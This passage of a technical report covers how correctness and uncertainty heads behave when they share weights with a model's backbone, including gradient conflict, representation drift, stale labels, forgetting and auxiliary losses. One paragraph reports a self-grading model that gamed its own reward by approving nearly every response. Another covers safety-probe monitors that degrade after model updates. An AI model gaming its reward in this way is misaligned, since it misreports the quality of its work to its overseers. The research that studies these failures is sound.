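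When Ma and colleagues removed the separation from DCPO, average accuracy on maths fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258. They attribute the difference to gradient interference, but removing the separation also lets the confidence reward act on the answer tokens, so a bad incentive could also explain the worse results. They also found that the size of the gradients fluctuated less during training under DCPO than under RLCR. This suggests less noisy training, but it doesn't show the angle between the two objectives' gradients.

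### A stop-gradient in image classification

A more direct test comes from older work on images, which builds on loss prediction. Yoo and Kweon (2019) developed this method in *Learning Loss for Active Learning* to decide which unlabelled images were most worth labelling. They attached a small module to several layers of an image model and trained it to predict the model's loss on each image. A correctness head is similar, but it predicts a grade of 0 or 1 instead of the loss.

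Yoo and Kweon trained the two parts jointly, minimising the model's loss plus λ times the module's loss. A squared error worked badly for the module because the losses it had to predict kept shrinking as the model improved. They instead used a ranking loss, which compares two images and penalises the module unless its score for the image with the higher loss is at least 1 above its score for the other. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the trained module ordered about 91% of pairs correctly. The model reached a final accuracy of 91.0% when the module selected the images for labelling, compared with 87.6% when they were chosen at random.

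Even this first version shared weights for only part of training. Yoo and Kweon stopped the module's gradient from reaching the image model after 120 of the 200 passes through the training data, and after 75 of 125 in their experiments on human poses. In this report's terms, they switched from joint training to a companion predictor.

Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues (2024) examined this conflict in *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties*. They took a vision transformer pretrained to classify images and trained its classification head alongside an uncertainty head, which predicts the loss, while the shared backbone kept learning. The two objectives damaged the backbone and both heads got worse, so the earlier implementation had to stop training at around the twelfth pass. With a stop-gradient before the uncertainty head, both heads trained stably, and the uncertainty head performed best at the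 end of training.

In a broader comparison on three image collections that the models had not trained on, Kirchhof and colleagues' improved method raised Recall@1 by 0.065 ± 0.012 and R-AUROC by 0.021 ± 0.030, where the ranges reflect variation across five random seeds. Recall@1 is the share of images whose nearest neighbour in the backbone's representations belongs to the same class. R-AUROC measures how well the uncertainty score separates images whose nearest neighbour belongs to a different class from those whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class.

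The gain in Recall@1 is well outside the noise, and it comes from avoiding damage to the pretrained backbone, which the improved method leaves unchanged. The gain in R-AUROC is within the noise. The improved method also dropped early stopping and replaced the squared error with Yoo and Kweon's ranking loss, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the stop-gradient. They are good evidence that sharing weights harmed the backbone and that protecting it did not measurably harm the predictor, but only weak evidence that a stop-gradient makes the predictor better.

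The evidence against PCGrad is even weaker. Kirchhof's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision* (2024), reports that a stop-gradient performed best and that PCGrad did not work in preliminary experiments, but it gives no figures. The thesis does show that the problem also occurs outside loss prediction. In a benchmark of methods for adding uncertainty estimates to image representations, 15 of 22 approaches had to trade off the quality of the representations against that of the uncertainty estimates. For one of them, the two objectives have the same optimum in theory, but in practice the gradients for the representations were orders of magnitude stronger than those for the uncertainty.

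Blocking the gradient can also make training faster, as with frozen probes, because the outputs of a finished backbone can be stored and reused. For a large vision transformer and seven passes through ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million images, this cut training time on one GPU from 18 days to 2 hours and 26 minutes, a speedup of about 180 times.

These results may not carry over to language models. Kirchhof and colleagues found that their head mainly detects ambiguity in the image itself, such as blur or tight cropping, and that its scores had about the same distribution on familiar and unfamiliar datasets. A language model is often wrong because it lacks a fact, and detecting that may require different changes to the backbone.

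Some systems built on language models already use a stop-gradient in this way. *ADAPT* (2026) trains a navigation system with reinforcement learning, using a value head that predicts future reward from the backbone's hidden states. It detaches those states first because the value loss can interfere with the policy, particularly while the head is still adapting to the scale of the rewards. A correctness head has a similar problem early in training. The gradient it sends to the hidden state is (p − y)·w, and before the head has learned anything, w is arbitrary and the errors are large, so the backbone would receive large updates in directions unrelated to correctness. Training the head behind a stop-gradient at first and removing it later would avoid this, whereas Yoo and Kweon's schedule let the gradient through at first and blocked it later.

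### When the objectives help each other

If g_correct in the first example were (1, 1), the cross term would be +2. The joint step would then lower the correctness loss by 0.4 and the task loss by 0.6, compared with 0.4 for a step on the task loss alone. This could happen if both objectives required the same features. For example, a model that learns to notice a dropped minus sign in a finished solution may also become less likely to drop one.

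The best evidence that learning to judge correctness can improve answering comes from training models to check answers in writing. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that rewarding a model only for verifying its own answers made it about as good at solving problems as standard training on solving them. The verification training must therefore have changed the shared weights in a way that also helped with answering. But written verification uses the same reasoning skills as answering, so the benefit may not extend to a head that maps a hidden state to a single number.

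*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) suggests another way for the objectives to align. It uses the model's probability for a response as the confidence, and trains the model to rank correct responses above wrong ones. The largest gradients come from correct responses that the model finds unlikely and wrong ones that it finds likely. Making those correct responses more likely and those wrong ones less likely improves both the ranking and the accuracy, because the confidence is also the chance of writing the response. This doesn't hold for a separate head, whose score can change while the response stays just as likely.

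*Prospective Hindsight* (2026) also reports gains in both task performance and calibration, across several model sizes, from a training signal based on the gap between how well the model expected to do and how well it did. Two objectives that share weights can therefore both improve. These gains don't show whether the gradients agreed, because both scores can rise even if the gradients conflict mildly throughout training, as in the rows of the table between 1 and 2.

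Agreement between gradients can be harmful when a model grades its own responses. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), one model writes responses and checks them against a list of requirements, and its verdicts become the reward. The model can raise its reward by writing better responses or by approving more of them. With simple weight sharing, it drifted towards approving almost every response, and its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell by about 19 points in 400 training steps, to well below where it started. Labels from an outside grader prevent this failure because the head is not rewarded for approving a wrong answer.

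### Measuring interference in a language model

Interference between the two objectives can be measured by the cosine of the angle between their gradients, g_task and g_correct, on the shared weights of a language model with a correctness head. No published study appears to report this cosine. The closest measurements are for other pairs of objectives, such as interpreting and generating images, whose gradients were nearly perpendicular.

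Nearly perpendicular gradients would not be surprising for a correctness head either. Two random directions in 65,536 dimensions, the size of the LoRA adapter for one matrix described earlier, typically have a cosine of about 0.004 in absolute value. Real gradients are not random, but the calculation shows how little interference to expect by default. If the two gradients have equal length, the joint step loses 1% of the task's progress at a cosine of −0.01 and about 70% at −0.7, the cosine in the first example.

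Measuring the cosine reliably in reinforcement learning takes many samples because each gradient depends on which responses the model samples. *GradAlign* (2026) estimated the cosines between gradients from training problems and validation problems for a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, then repeated the estimates with new samples. The correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.30 with 32 responses per problem, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512. GRPO often samples only eight responses per problem, so the cosine from a single training batch would be weak evidence of whether the objectives conflict.

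Gradient conflict would be easier to measure with a supervised correctness loss on recorded answers, because the text and labels stay fixed while the researcher computes both gradients. The researcher would need to repeat the measurement throughout training and for each layer, since averaging over the whole network could hide a conflict confined to a few layers. The measurement should also be combined with the test suggested earlier for CREDO, which compares training with and without a stop-gradient. If the cosine between the gradients were clearly negative and the run without the stop-gradient lost accuracy, interference would be the likely cause. If the cosine stayed near zero and accuracy still fell, the cause would have to be something else, such as curvature or the gradual loss of abilities that the training batches don't test.

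## How drifting representations and stale labels weaken a predictor

A stop-gradient keeps the correctness head's loss from changing the backbone, but further training of the backbone can still weaken the head in two ways. It can cause representation drift, where the hidden states change and the head applies its weights to features it was not fitted to. It can also make the head's labels stale by changing which questions the model gets right, so that the head predicts mistakes the model no longer makes. Refitting the head to the new hidden states can repair drift, but refitting it with stale labels trains it to predict the old mistakes again.

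### When the hidden states move

Suppose the hidden states of right answers form a round cloud, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and those of wrong answers form another cloud of the same shape. The centres are 2 apart. The best linear head points its weight vector w along the line between the centres, and its AUROC is

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where d is the distance between the centres measured along w, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With d = 2, AUROC is 0.92.

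Suppose further training rotates the line between the centres by 60 degrees. Along the old w, the centres are now only 2 × cos 60° = 1 apart, so the old head's AUROC falls to 0.76. The clouds are still as far apart as before, so a head refitted along the new line gets 0.92 again. A rotation of 30 degrees would have lowered the old head's AUROC only to 0.89, while one of 90 degrees would have lowered it to chance (0.5).

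Drift can also ruin calibration without affecting ranking. If training moves both clouds by 1 in the direction of w, every answer's score rises but the order stays the same. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a typical wrong answer's score would rise from 0.12 to 0.50. Platt scaling on new graded answers could correct this. If training instead brings the clouds closer together, no linear head can recover the lost separation.

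### When the answers change

Stale labels can do damage even if the hidden states stay the same. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right before further training and 600 right afterwards, but 80 questions have gone from right to wrong and 80 from wrong to right. A head that predicted the old results perfectly, with a score of 1 for every success and 0 for every failure, now does this:

| Head's score | Now right | Now wrong |
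|---|---|---|
| 1 | 520 | 80 |
| 0 | 80 | 320 |

Counting ties as half, its AUROC is

(520 × 320 + ½ × (520 × 80 + 80 × 320)) / (600 × 400) = 0.83

The predictor's ECE has risen from 0 to 0.16, but a developer who looked only at the model's accuracy would see no change. If the model samples its answers, some will also flip between correct and incorrect across two runs of the same model. A fair measure of staleness therefore compares the flips after an update with the flips between two runs without one.

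Stale labels most directly affect heads that read only the question, because each label records whether a particular model answered correctly, which can change when the model does. A head that also reads the answer is less affected. For example, 418 is a wrong answer to 17 × 24 whichever model wrote it, so its label stays correct. However, the head's training data may include errors that the new model rarely makes and few examples of the new errors it does make.

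Drifting representations and stale labels do not affect a frozen probe until someone updates the backbone. In joint training, both can arise at every step, which is why Kapoor and colleagues warned about evolving labels. Both problems also affect a companion predictor. Continued training lets its head adapt to the changes, but training the head on stored past answers means trading off more examples against more recent ones.

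### How quickly probes age

Three studies from 2026 measure drift without stale labels because their probes predict facts about a given text, which don't change when the model does. None of the probes predicts whether the model's own answer is correct.

In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) follow a model through reinforcement learning on code. Their prompts pair several names with tasks, add distracting text, and then ask for the task that belongs to one name. A probe on the last token of the question predicts that task. The accuracy of a probe fitted on the base model and left unchanged fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during training. When the probe was refitted at each checkpoint, accuracy fell only to 0.792.

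Refitting therefore recovered about half of the loss, rather than all of it as in the rotation example. The rest could be information that the model lost or information that became harder for a linear probe to read. This remaining loss is also less certain than the frozen probe's decline, because Ravulapalli and Chadha found no clear trend in a refitted probe's accuracy in another test on code-trained checkpoints, which covered 2,400 steps. They acknowledge that gaps in their released data and code limit independent reproduction.

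Ordinary fine-tuning can have similar effects. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted linear probes for four safety-related properties, such as whether a prompt is harmful, on two models with about two and seven billion parameters. The probes then stayed fixed while the models went through 12 kinds of update. Some updates were quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision. Others added a LoRA adapter, merged one into the weights, or trained one on a quantised model (QLoRA):

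| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes losing at least 0.05 | Probes ending below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA adapter | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA adapter | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The damage also depended heavily on what the probe detected. Across all the updates, 57% of probes for personal information lost at least 0.05, compared with 8% of probes for whether a prompt called for refusal. These rates differ too much to assume that either applies to correctness heads. In a smaller check, probes on the model's responses lost 0.082, compared with 0.030 for probes on prompts. Heads that read the end of an answer may also be more vulnerable, but the check covered only 12 combinations of model, probe and update.

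In *Represented but misread* (November 2026), Laubrock found that post-training moves a model's states most at the end of the prompt, where many correctness heads take their input. The study covers six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. Its probes predict whether a person or an AI wrote a German text, whether a statement is true, and whether a hotel review is genuine.

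Laubrock fitted probes on the base model and tested them on the post-trained one, then did the reverse, and measured the average loss in units of d from the formula above. For the authorship task, probes that read the text itself lost 0.15 or less on average at every depth. Many of those probes had the highest score the test could register, which could hide some drift, but on short chat messages, where scores had room to fall, the largest loss was only 0.16. At the last token of the prompt, the average losses in the upper third of the layers were 0.7 to 1.9 for authorship and 0.5 to 1.1 for the other tasks, except that one model showed no loss on negated statements. The 60-degree rotation caused a loss of 1, which was enough to lower a probe's score from 0.92 to 0.76.

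A deployed head could do worse than this. Laubrock standardised each model's states separately, which removes any simple shift or rescaling, but a head left unchanged since the update would receive states without that correction.

New probes trained on the post-trained models usually did well on truth. For statements about a range of facts, their d differed from that of the base-model probes by −0.25 to +0.14 across the six models. On authorship, d sometimes fell further, by up to 0.90 in the upper layers of one small model. Post-training thus mostly moved the information about truth, while for authorship it sometimes also left part of the information inaccessible to a linear probe.

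A correctness head can drift less than these results suggest. Ni and colleagues' CoCal head had AUROCs between 0.869 and 0.893 across stages of its backbone's training.

### BackPlay

The most direct comparison of frozen and joint training comes from BackPlay, which Liu and colleagues designed to avoid both drift and stale labels. BackPlay adds a correction head to a diffusion language model, which fills in a masked answer several tokens at a time. The model chooses each token without accounting for the others chosen in the same step, so they may conflict, and it normally can't change them later.

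BackPlay's head estimates the probability that each visible token is correct. It reads the next-to-last layer during a pass that the model makes anyway. Every few steps, the system masks the tokens most likely to be wrong again if their estimated chance of error exceeds a threshold, and the model refills them with more context. In the experiment on joint training, the threshold was 0.75 and the system could mask at most two tokens every fourth step.

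To make a training example, the method masks some tokens in a reference text. The frozen model receives a version with more tokens masked and predicts the missing ones. Some of its most confident predictions then replace the true tokens in the less heavily masked version. The head receives this mixture and learns which visible tokens match the reference. It therefore trains on mistakes that the deployed model makes early on, alongside later context that can reveal them. Each label records only whether one token matches the reference, so a valid alternative wording counts as an error, and a token labelled correct can still belong to a wrong solution.

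For the comparison, Liu and colleagues used a diffusion model with one billion parameters, already fine-tuned on maths, and a head with 90 million. One version trained only the head. The other also updated the backbone, using the sum of its usual loss and the head's loss. These are the accuracies on GSM8K:

| Model | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, no head | 61.33% | – |
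| Joint training | 60.56% | 62.62% |
| Frozen backbone (BackPlay) | 61.33% | 63.46% |

Joint training scored 0.77 points lower without correction and 0.84 points lower with it. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so these gaps are about 10 and 11 questions. The standard error of a single accuracy near 61% is 1.3 points. Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise because only the questions on which they differ affect the gap. But if they differed on a tenth of the questions, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.87 points, larger than either gap. That error reflects only the choice of test questions. Training with different random seeds would add further variation, and the table gives one figure per method.

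The two versions also differed in their training settings, not only in whether the backbone changed. The frozen version trained the head with a learning rate of 0.002, while joint training used the original fine-tuning settings, with a rate of 0.0002. However, Liu and colleagues tried three weights for the head's loss in joint training and reported the best result, which should favour joint training. They don't claim that joint training is harmful in general.

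The results also do not show that joint training produced a worse head. Correction raised accuracy by 2.13 points with the frozen backbone and by 2.06 points with joint training, so almost all of the final gap existed before correction. These figures measure task accuracy, and the comparison does not report either head's AUROC. Flagging wrong tokens improves the final answers only if the backbone then replaces them with better ones.

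Another of their experiments shows how loosely the two measures are connected. It uses LLaDA, a diffusion model with eight billion parameters, on GSM8K with four tokens filled in per step:

| Tokens masked again | Accuracy | Average passes through the backbone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.18% | 39.8 |
| Chosen at random | 63.08% | 58.7 |
| Chosen by a head trained on random wrong tokens | 58.38% | 40.5 |
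| Chosen by a head trained on the model's own errors | 67.48% | 50.4 |

Masking tokens at random gave about 60% of the improvement from BackPlay's head, though random masking used more passes. A rise in accuracy after correction therefore comes partly from giving the model another try.

The comparison between the two trained heads is relevant to stale labels. Training on random wrong tokens instead of the model's own errors lowered accuracy by nine points, and a difference in the number of passes can't explain the whole drop. At three tokens per step, the head trained on random tokens used 52.7 passes, slightly more than BackPlay used at four, but reached only 63.61%. A head evidently needs to be trained on the kinds of mistakes it will encounter in use. Random tokens are an extreme mismatch, though, and mistakes from a slightly older version of the same model would be much closer to the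 current ones.

### RemeDi and PRISM

RemeDi and PRISM also let a diffusion model revise its tokens, but they train the backbone as well as the part that judges the tokens. In *Don't Settle Too Early*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built RemeDi from LLaDA by adding a second stack of layers that gives each position a confidence score. During supervised training, they masked some tokens and replaced others with random ones. The target score was 1 for an original token and 0 for a random replacement.

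For a masked position, the target is the probability that the model currently gives to the right token. If training raises that probability from 0.3 to 0.8, the target rises with it, so this label can't go stale. A stop-gradient on the target prevents the backbone from changing its predictions merely to match the score. The visible errors are random tokens, which makes them less realistic. A later stage of reinforcement learning partly compensates by rewarding complete attempts in which the model has to deal with its own mistakes.

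Huang and colleagues compared RemeDi's supervised stage with ordinary fine-tuning under the same settings. RemeDi was more accurate on all four tests: 83.6% against 83.1% on GSM8K, 42.7% against 40.1% on MATH-500, and, on two programming tests, 50.0% against 48.2% on HumanEval and 44.0% against 43.4% on MBPP. Some of these gaps are tiny. The 1.8-point gap on HumanEval amounts to three of its 164 problems.

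These results make it unlikely that joint training does much damage to the system as a whole. They are consistent with BackPlay's, where the jointly trained model with correction also beat the fine-tuned model without it, by 1.3 points. Huang and colleagues did not include a frozen backbone in their comparison or report the jointly trained model's accuracy with remasking turned off, so a larger benefit from correction could be hiding any harm to the backbone.

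PRISM, the method in *Fine-Tuning Masked Diffusion for Provable Self-Correction* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), trains a head on the model's own errors. It masks part of a text, lets the model fill in a few positions, and trains the head to predict whether each new token matches the original. Training also updates either the backbone or a LoRA adapter inside it, and keeps the usual diffusion loss to preserve the model's ability to fill in text. No gradient passes through the step where the model fills in tokens.

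Kim and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, the best possible score for a token is the probability that it is the right one given the rest of the visible text. This target depends on the texts in the training data, not on which model filled in the token, so errors from an older version of the model still have valid labels. But the model version does affect which errors are most common in the head's training data. BackPlay's experiment with random tokens showed that this can matter a great deal when data is limited.

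If the score depends on the text and not on which model wrote it, the same head should work on another model's output. Kim and colleagues tested this by having the original LLaDA write programs while a PRISM-tuned copy judged the tokens. Accuracy on HumanEval rose from 23.2% to 34.1%, or about 18 more problems solved.

With PRISM used for both jobs, accuracy on HumanEval was 39.0% at 512 sampling steps, compared with 34.1% without remasking and 34.8% with random remasking. At 1,024 steps, random remasking did about as well as PRISM (42.5% and 42.7%). All of these figures use the backbone after PRISM training, so they measure what the head adds but not how the training changed the backbone. PRISM's calibration test is similarly limited because it compared the head's scores with the tuned model's own token probabilities. The two matched closely, but that doesn't show that either is accurate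 about the text.

### Realigning, refitting and relabelling

Drift takes less work to fix than stale labels because the old graded texts are still usable. Duan refitted probes on the updated models' states in 42 cases, recovering a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Drift can also be corrected without labels, by running the same prompts through the old and new models and using the pairs of states to fit a matrix A that maps new states back to old ones. The original head then takes A·h as input instead of h. In the rotation example, A would turn the states back by 60 degrees.

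This realignment repaired all 111 probes that needed it. A probe counted as repaired if it recovered half of its loss or got back above 0.70. That criterion is lenient, but the typical repair was much better than it required. Probes for personal information scored 0.855 before the update, lost 0.13 to 0.15 after it, and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861 with realignment. Using random matrices or mismatched pairs of states made the probes worse, so the repair depended on matching the two models' states.

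Realignment would correct a correctness head for drifted representations but not for stale labels. Mapping the new states back to the old ones restores the head's old predictions, and for a question-only head some of those are now wrong. In the example with 160 flipped questions, perfect realignment would leave AUROC at 0.83. Correcting the remaining errors requires new, graded answers from the current model. A simple probe needn't require many, since Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues needed only about 160 questions to fit one.

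If the head takes the answer's hidden states as input, a developer can check whether drift or stale labels are causing the errors before collecting a full new dataset. The old answers still have valid grades, so running them through the updated model and scoring them with the old head shows the effect of drift alone. The developer can then refit the head on the hidden states from that run and test it on a small batch of new answers from the updated model. If it still does much worse than a head fitted to new answers, the model's mistakes have changed and the developer needs new training data.

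### Tuning first and fitting the probe last

In HARISSA, Alkiek and colleagues deliberately create both problems when they tune a model with LoRA, then remove them when they fit the final probes. During tuning, they use temporary linear heads whose labels are grades of the untuned model's answers. By the end, the adapter has changed the hidden states, and the tuned model may no longer give those answers. So they discard the heads, have the tuned model answer the training questions, and fit the final probes to its hidden states and the grades of its new answers. They calibrate the scores on a separate set of questions.

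To check whether tuning had harmed the answers, Alkiek and colleagues compared the model before and after it, with probes fitted to each. These are the results for the four-billion-parameter model, with AUROC for the probe at the end of the answer. MedMCQA consists of medical entrance exam questions and BBH of general reasoning problems:

| Task | AUROC, untuned | AUROC, tuned | Accuracy, untuned | Accuracy, tuned |
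|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, direct answer | 0.716 | 0.840 | 78.6% | 78.8% |
| MedQA, with reasoning | 0.812 | 0.818 | 84.8% | 86.2% |
| MedMCQA, direct answer | 0.680 | 0.759 | 63.0% | 63.6% |
| MedMCQA, with reasoning | 0.716 | 0.746 | 66.9% | 68.6% |
| BBH, direct answer | 0.752 | 0.914 | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| BBH, with reasoning | 0.852 | 0.928 | 89.1% | 90.6% |

Tuning improved the probe's AUROC in every row, and by at least 0.08 for all three kinds of direct answer. Probes at the end of the question gained much less, at most 0.045. Accuracy rose in five rows and fell in one, by at most 1.7 points. Because accuracy hardly changed, the AUROCs are reasonably comparable even though each model is judged on its own answers. In the other sizes of the model, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, accuracy changed by at most one point.

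This is good evidence that a correctness loss can change the states a probe reads without making the answers much worse. But it comes from one training run per model, on multiple-choice questions from the same tasks the model was tuned on. The comparison also does not include a larger frozen head, such as Gnosis.

Tuning also improved HARISSA as a whole. On MedQA, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.7%, and the average time per question fell from 36.5 to 33.0 seconds. On BBH, accuracy rose from 86.1% to 88.7%, and time fell from 13.8 to 11.7 seconds. Accuracy rose most on MedMCQA, from 63.0% to 68.5%, but time per question also rose, from 7.9 to 38.4 seconds, so most of that gain could come from the tuned system reasoning more often.

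Alkiek and colleagues do not report how well the discarded heads perform on the tuned model's answers. Comparing them with the new probes on those answers would show how much the last step adds. If the heads did nearly as well, it would mean that they had adapted to the changing hidden states during training and that the tuned model's mistakes were still close to those in the original labels.

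## How auxiliary losses limit forgetting

Tuning changed HARISSA's accuracy by less than two points, but training a backbone to predict correctness can do much more damage. A model that trains on one narrow task often gets worse at others, which researchers call forgetting. The usual protection is an auxiliary loss, an extra term that penalises the backbone for losing its ability to write ordinary text. Training then minimises

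L = (1 − λ)·L_correct + λ·L_aux

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the auxiliary loss counts. Here L_aux takes the place of L_task, because the model can already answer questions and only has to keep that ability.

An auxiliary loss can keep tuning from making the model's answers worse, which matters only if the tuned weights also generate those answers. It can also improve the predictor, since hidden states that still support general text may work better on new questions than states reshaped to fit a few thousand labels. That is the only reason to add the loss when tuning a separate copy that doesn't generate the answers. Frozen probes don't need an auxiliary loss because their training doesn't change the backbone, and companion predictors don't need one because a stop-gradient keeps the correctness loss from changing it.

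### The language-modelling loss and the KL penalty

The simpler auxiliary loss is ordinary next-token prediction. For a text of T tokens, x_1 to x_T, it is

L_LM = −(1/T)·Σ_t log q(x_t | x_<t)

where q is the tuned model's probability and x_<t stands for the tokens before position t. The KL penalty instead compares all of the tuned model's next-token probabilities with the original model's, p:

L_KL = (1/T)·Σ_t Σ_v q(v | x_<t)·log[q(v | x_<t) / p(v | x_<t)]

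The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Computing p takes a second forward pass, this time through the original model. With LoRA, switching the adapter off for that pass avoids storing a second copy of the model.

Suppose only three tokens, A, B and C, could come next. The original model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the tuned model gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The penalty at this position is

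KL(tuned‖original) = 0.6·log(0.6/0.7) + 0.3·log(0.3/0.2) + 0.1·log(0.1/0.1) ≈ −0.0925 + 0.1216 + 0 ≈ 0.029

The KL penalty would be zero only if the two sets of probabilities matched. Suppose the training text has B at this position. The change that increases the KL penalty has reduced the language-modelling loss there from −log 0.2 = 1.61 to −log 0.3 = 1.20. On average, the language-modelling loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training text, whatever the original model would have written. It therefore affects the weights from the first step, when the tuned model is still identical to the original and the KL penalty has no gradient.

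If the original model generated the training text, A follows 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%, so the original probabilities minimise the average language-modelling loss as well as the KL penalty. But the language-modelling loss has a noisier gradient, because it counts only the sampled token as correct at each position, while the KL penalty uses all the probabilities at once.

The order of the two models in the KL formula also matters. If the original model splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the tuned model gives them 0.99 and 0.01, KL(tuned‖original) is 0.64 and KL(original‖tuned) is 1.61. The second version penalises the tuned model much more for giving little probability to a token that the original would often produce.

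### Replaying the model's own text

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) compare the two losses on replay data, which is text like the data a model learned from earlier. They use KL(original‖tuned) for the penalty. They also test text that the model wrote itself and substitute text from another source, because developers often lack the original pretraining data.

One experiment used a model with 205 million parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and then fine-tuned on maths. The KL penalty led to the least forgetting, whether the replay text was real or generated by the model, and the language-modelling loss did almost as well. LoRA with neither loss learned less maths than full fine-tuning and forgot more, so training only a small adapter does not by itself protect against forgetting.

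The choice of loss mattered much more when Marek and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Llama's pretraining data isn't public, so they took substitute text from the data for OLMo 3, another language model. They also had Llama generate its own replay text, prompted with only the marker that opens a text. This text included medical abstracts, stories and Python programs. The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting with either kind of text, as measured by accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. Llama forgot more with the language-modelling loss on the substitute text than with no protection. They suggest that this loss forced the model to learn a new distribution of text, which is the pull towards the training text described above.

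A lower learning rate also reduced forgetting, but the models then needed more steps to reach the same result. Replay let them train at a high learning rate without forgetting much.

If a model has no room for new information, no auxiliary loss can let it learn without forgetting. Marek and colleagues trained a model with six million parameters on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 per parameter, and found that it could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. Changing the weight of the penalty improved one language and worsened the other. Training a correctness head is unlikely to reach this limit. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that transformers can store two to four bits per parameter, so a model with seven billion parameters can hold at least 14 billion bits. The 20,000 yes-or-no labels that Kapoor and colleagues trained on contain at most 20,000 bits.

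### Detecting invented names and dates

In those experiments, the new task was also next-token prediction. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) tested both losses with a head that detects invented or incorrect entities, such as names, dates and citations, while the model writes a long answer. A single grade would be of little use for such an answer, which can contain dozens of true and false details.

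To make the labels, the researchers collected long answers to prompts about subjects such as medicine, law and famous people. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web for evidence, and marked each entity as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The last two counted as hallucinated. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with 84% of the labels. In another check, the researchers planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. The labelling process caught 80.6% of them, but also flagged 15.8% of correct entities. Some of a detector's apparent mistakes will therefore be labelling errors.

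The detector is a linear head that reads hidden states about 95% of the way up the model and gives each token a probability of belonging to a hallucinated entity. The linear version trains only this head. The LoRA version also trains adapters in all the layers below it. Both use the loss

L_probe = (1 − ω)·Σ_i w_i·BCE(y_i, p_i) + ω·Σ_s BCE(y_s, max p_i in s)

where BCE is the binary cross-entropy defined earlier, i runs over tokens and s over entities. The first sum grades every token, with a weight w_i of 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 for the rest. The second grades only the highest-scoring token in each entity. In "born in 2002", the mistake may lie only in the last digits, so it would be wrong to demand a high score for every token. Training moves ω from 0 to 1, starting with feedback on every token and ending with the most informative one in each entity.

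At test time, an entity's score is also the highest score of any of its tokens. AUROC is then the chance that a hallucinated entity scores higher than a supported one. For maths, a solution's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, and its label is whether the final answer is wrong.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, linear | Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | Llama-3.3-70B, linear | Llama-3.3-70B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
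| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.854 | 0.894 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 0.856 | 0.896 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA | 0.918 | 0.965 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH | 0.845 | 0.885 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

LoRA did better than the linear probe in all eight comparisons, usually by about 0.04, including on the medical and maths questions, which were not in the training data. This is strong evidence that training through the backbone can improve on a linear probe, though Obeso and colleagues did not test a larger frozen head.

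A separate head also mattered. Another experiment instead used LoRA to train the models to answer yes or no when asked whether a sentence contained a hallucination. This worked only slightly better than asking the models without this training, which gave AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Kapoor and colleagues, however, had found that posing correctness as a question helped for short answers.

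### What protection costs the detector

The LoRA detectors in the table above used a language-modelling loss with λ = 0.01. Obeso and colleagues then varied the loss and its weight for Llama-3.1-8B, and measured what happened to the model's own writing with the adapter switched on. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the tuned model's response to the original's on a set of difficult chat prompts, so an unchanged model gets 50%. The KL column gives the average divergence per token from the original model:

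| Detector | KL | Win rate | MMLU | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.8535 |
| LoRA, no auxiliary loss | 0.1048 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.8938 |
| LoRA, language-modelling loss, λ = 0.01 | 0.0502 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.8938 |
| LoRA, language-modelling loss, λ = 0.5 | 0.0610 | 47.2% | 72.1% | 0.8880 |
| LoRA, KL penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.0506 | 32.5% | 67.6% | 0.8939 |
| LoRA, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.0046 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.8898 |

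Without an auxiliary loss, LoRA raised the AUROC by 0.040 but lowered the win rate by 14 points and the MMLU score by 7.5 points. Both drops are far larger than the error in those measures, so training with a correctness loss and no auxiliary loss can seriously damage a model. With a KL weight of 0.5, the detector kept 90% of its AUROC gain, while the MMLU score and win rate were about the same as the original model's.

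The win rate of 52.8% probably doesn't mean the tuned model was better than the original. Its 90% confidence interval just excludes 50%, but so does the interval for a KL weight of 0.9999, where the win rate was 46.3%. A penalty that heavy should keep the model very close to the original. Win rates evidently vary by a few points for reasons the intervals don't account for, such as differences between training runs.

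A weight of 0.01 was too low for either loss, recovering about half of the drop on MMLU and none of the drop in win rate. The AUROCs in the first table therefore come from detectors whose adapters would make the answers considerably worse if left on, at least for the smaller model.

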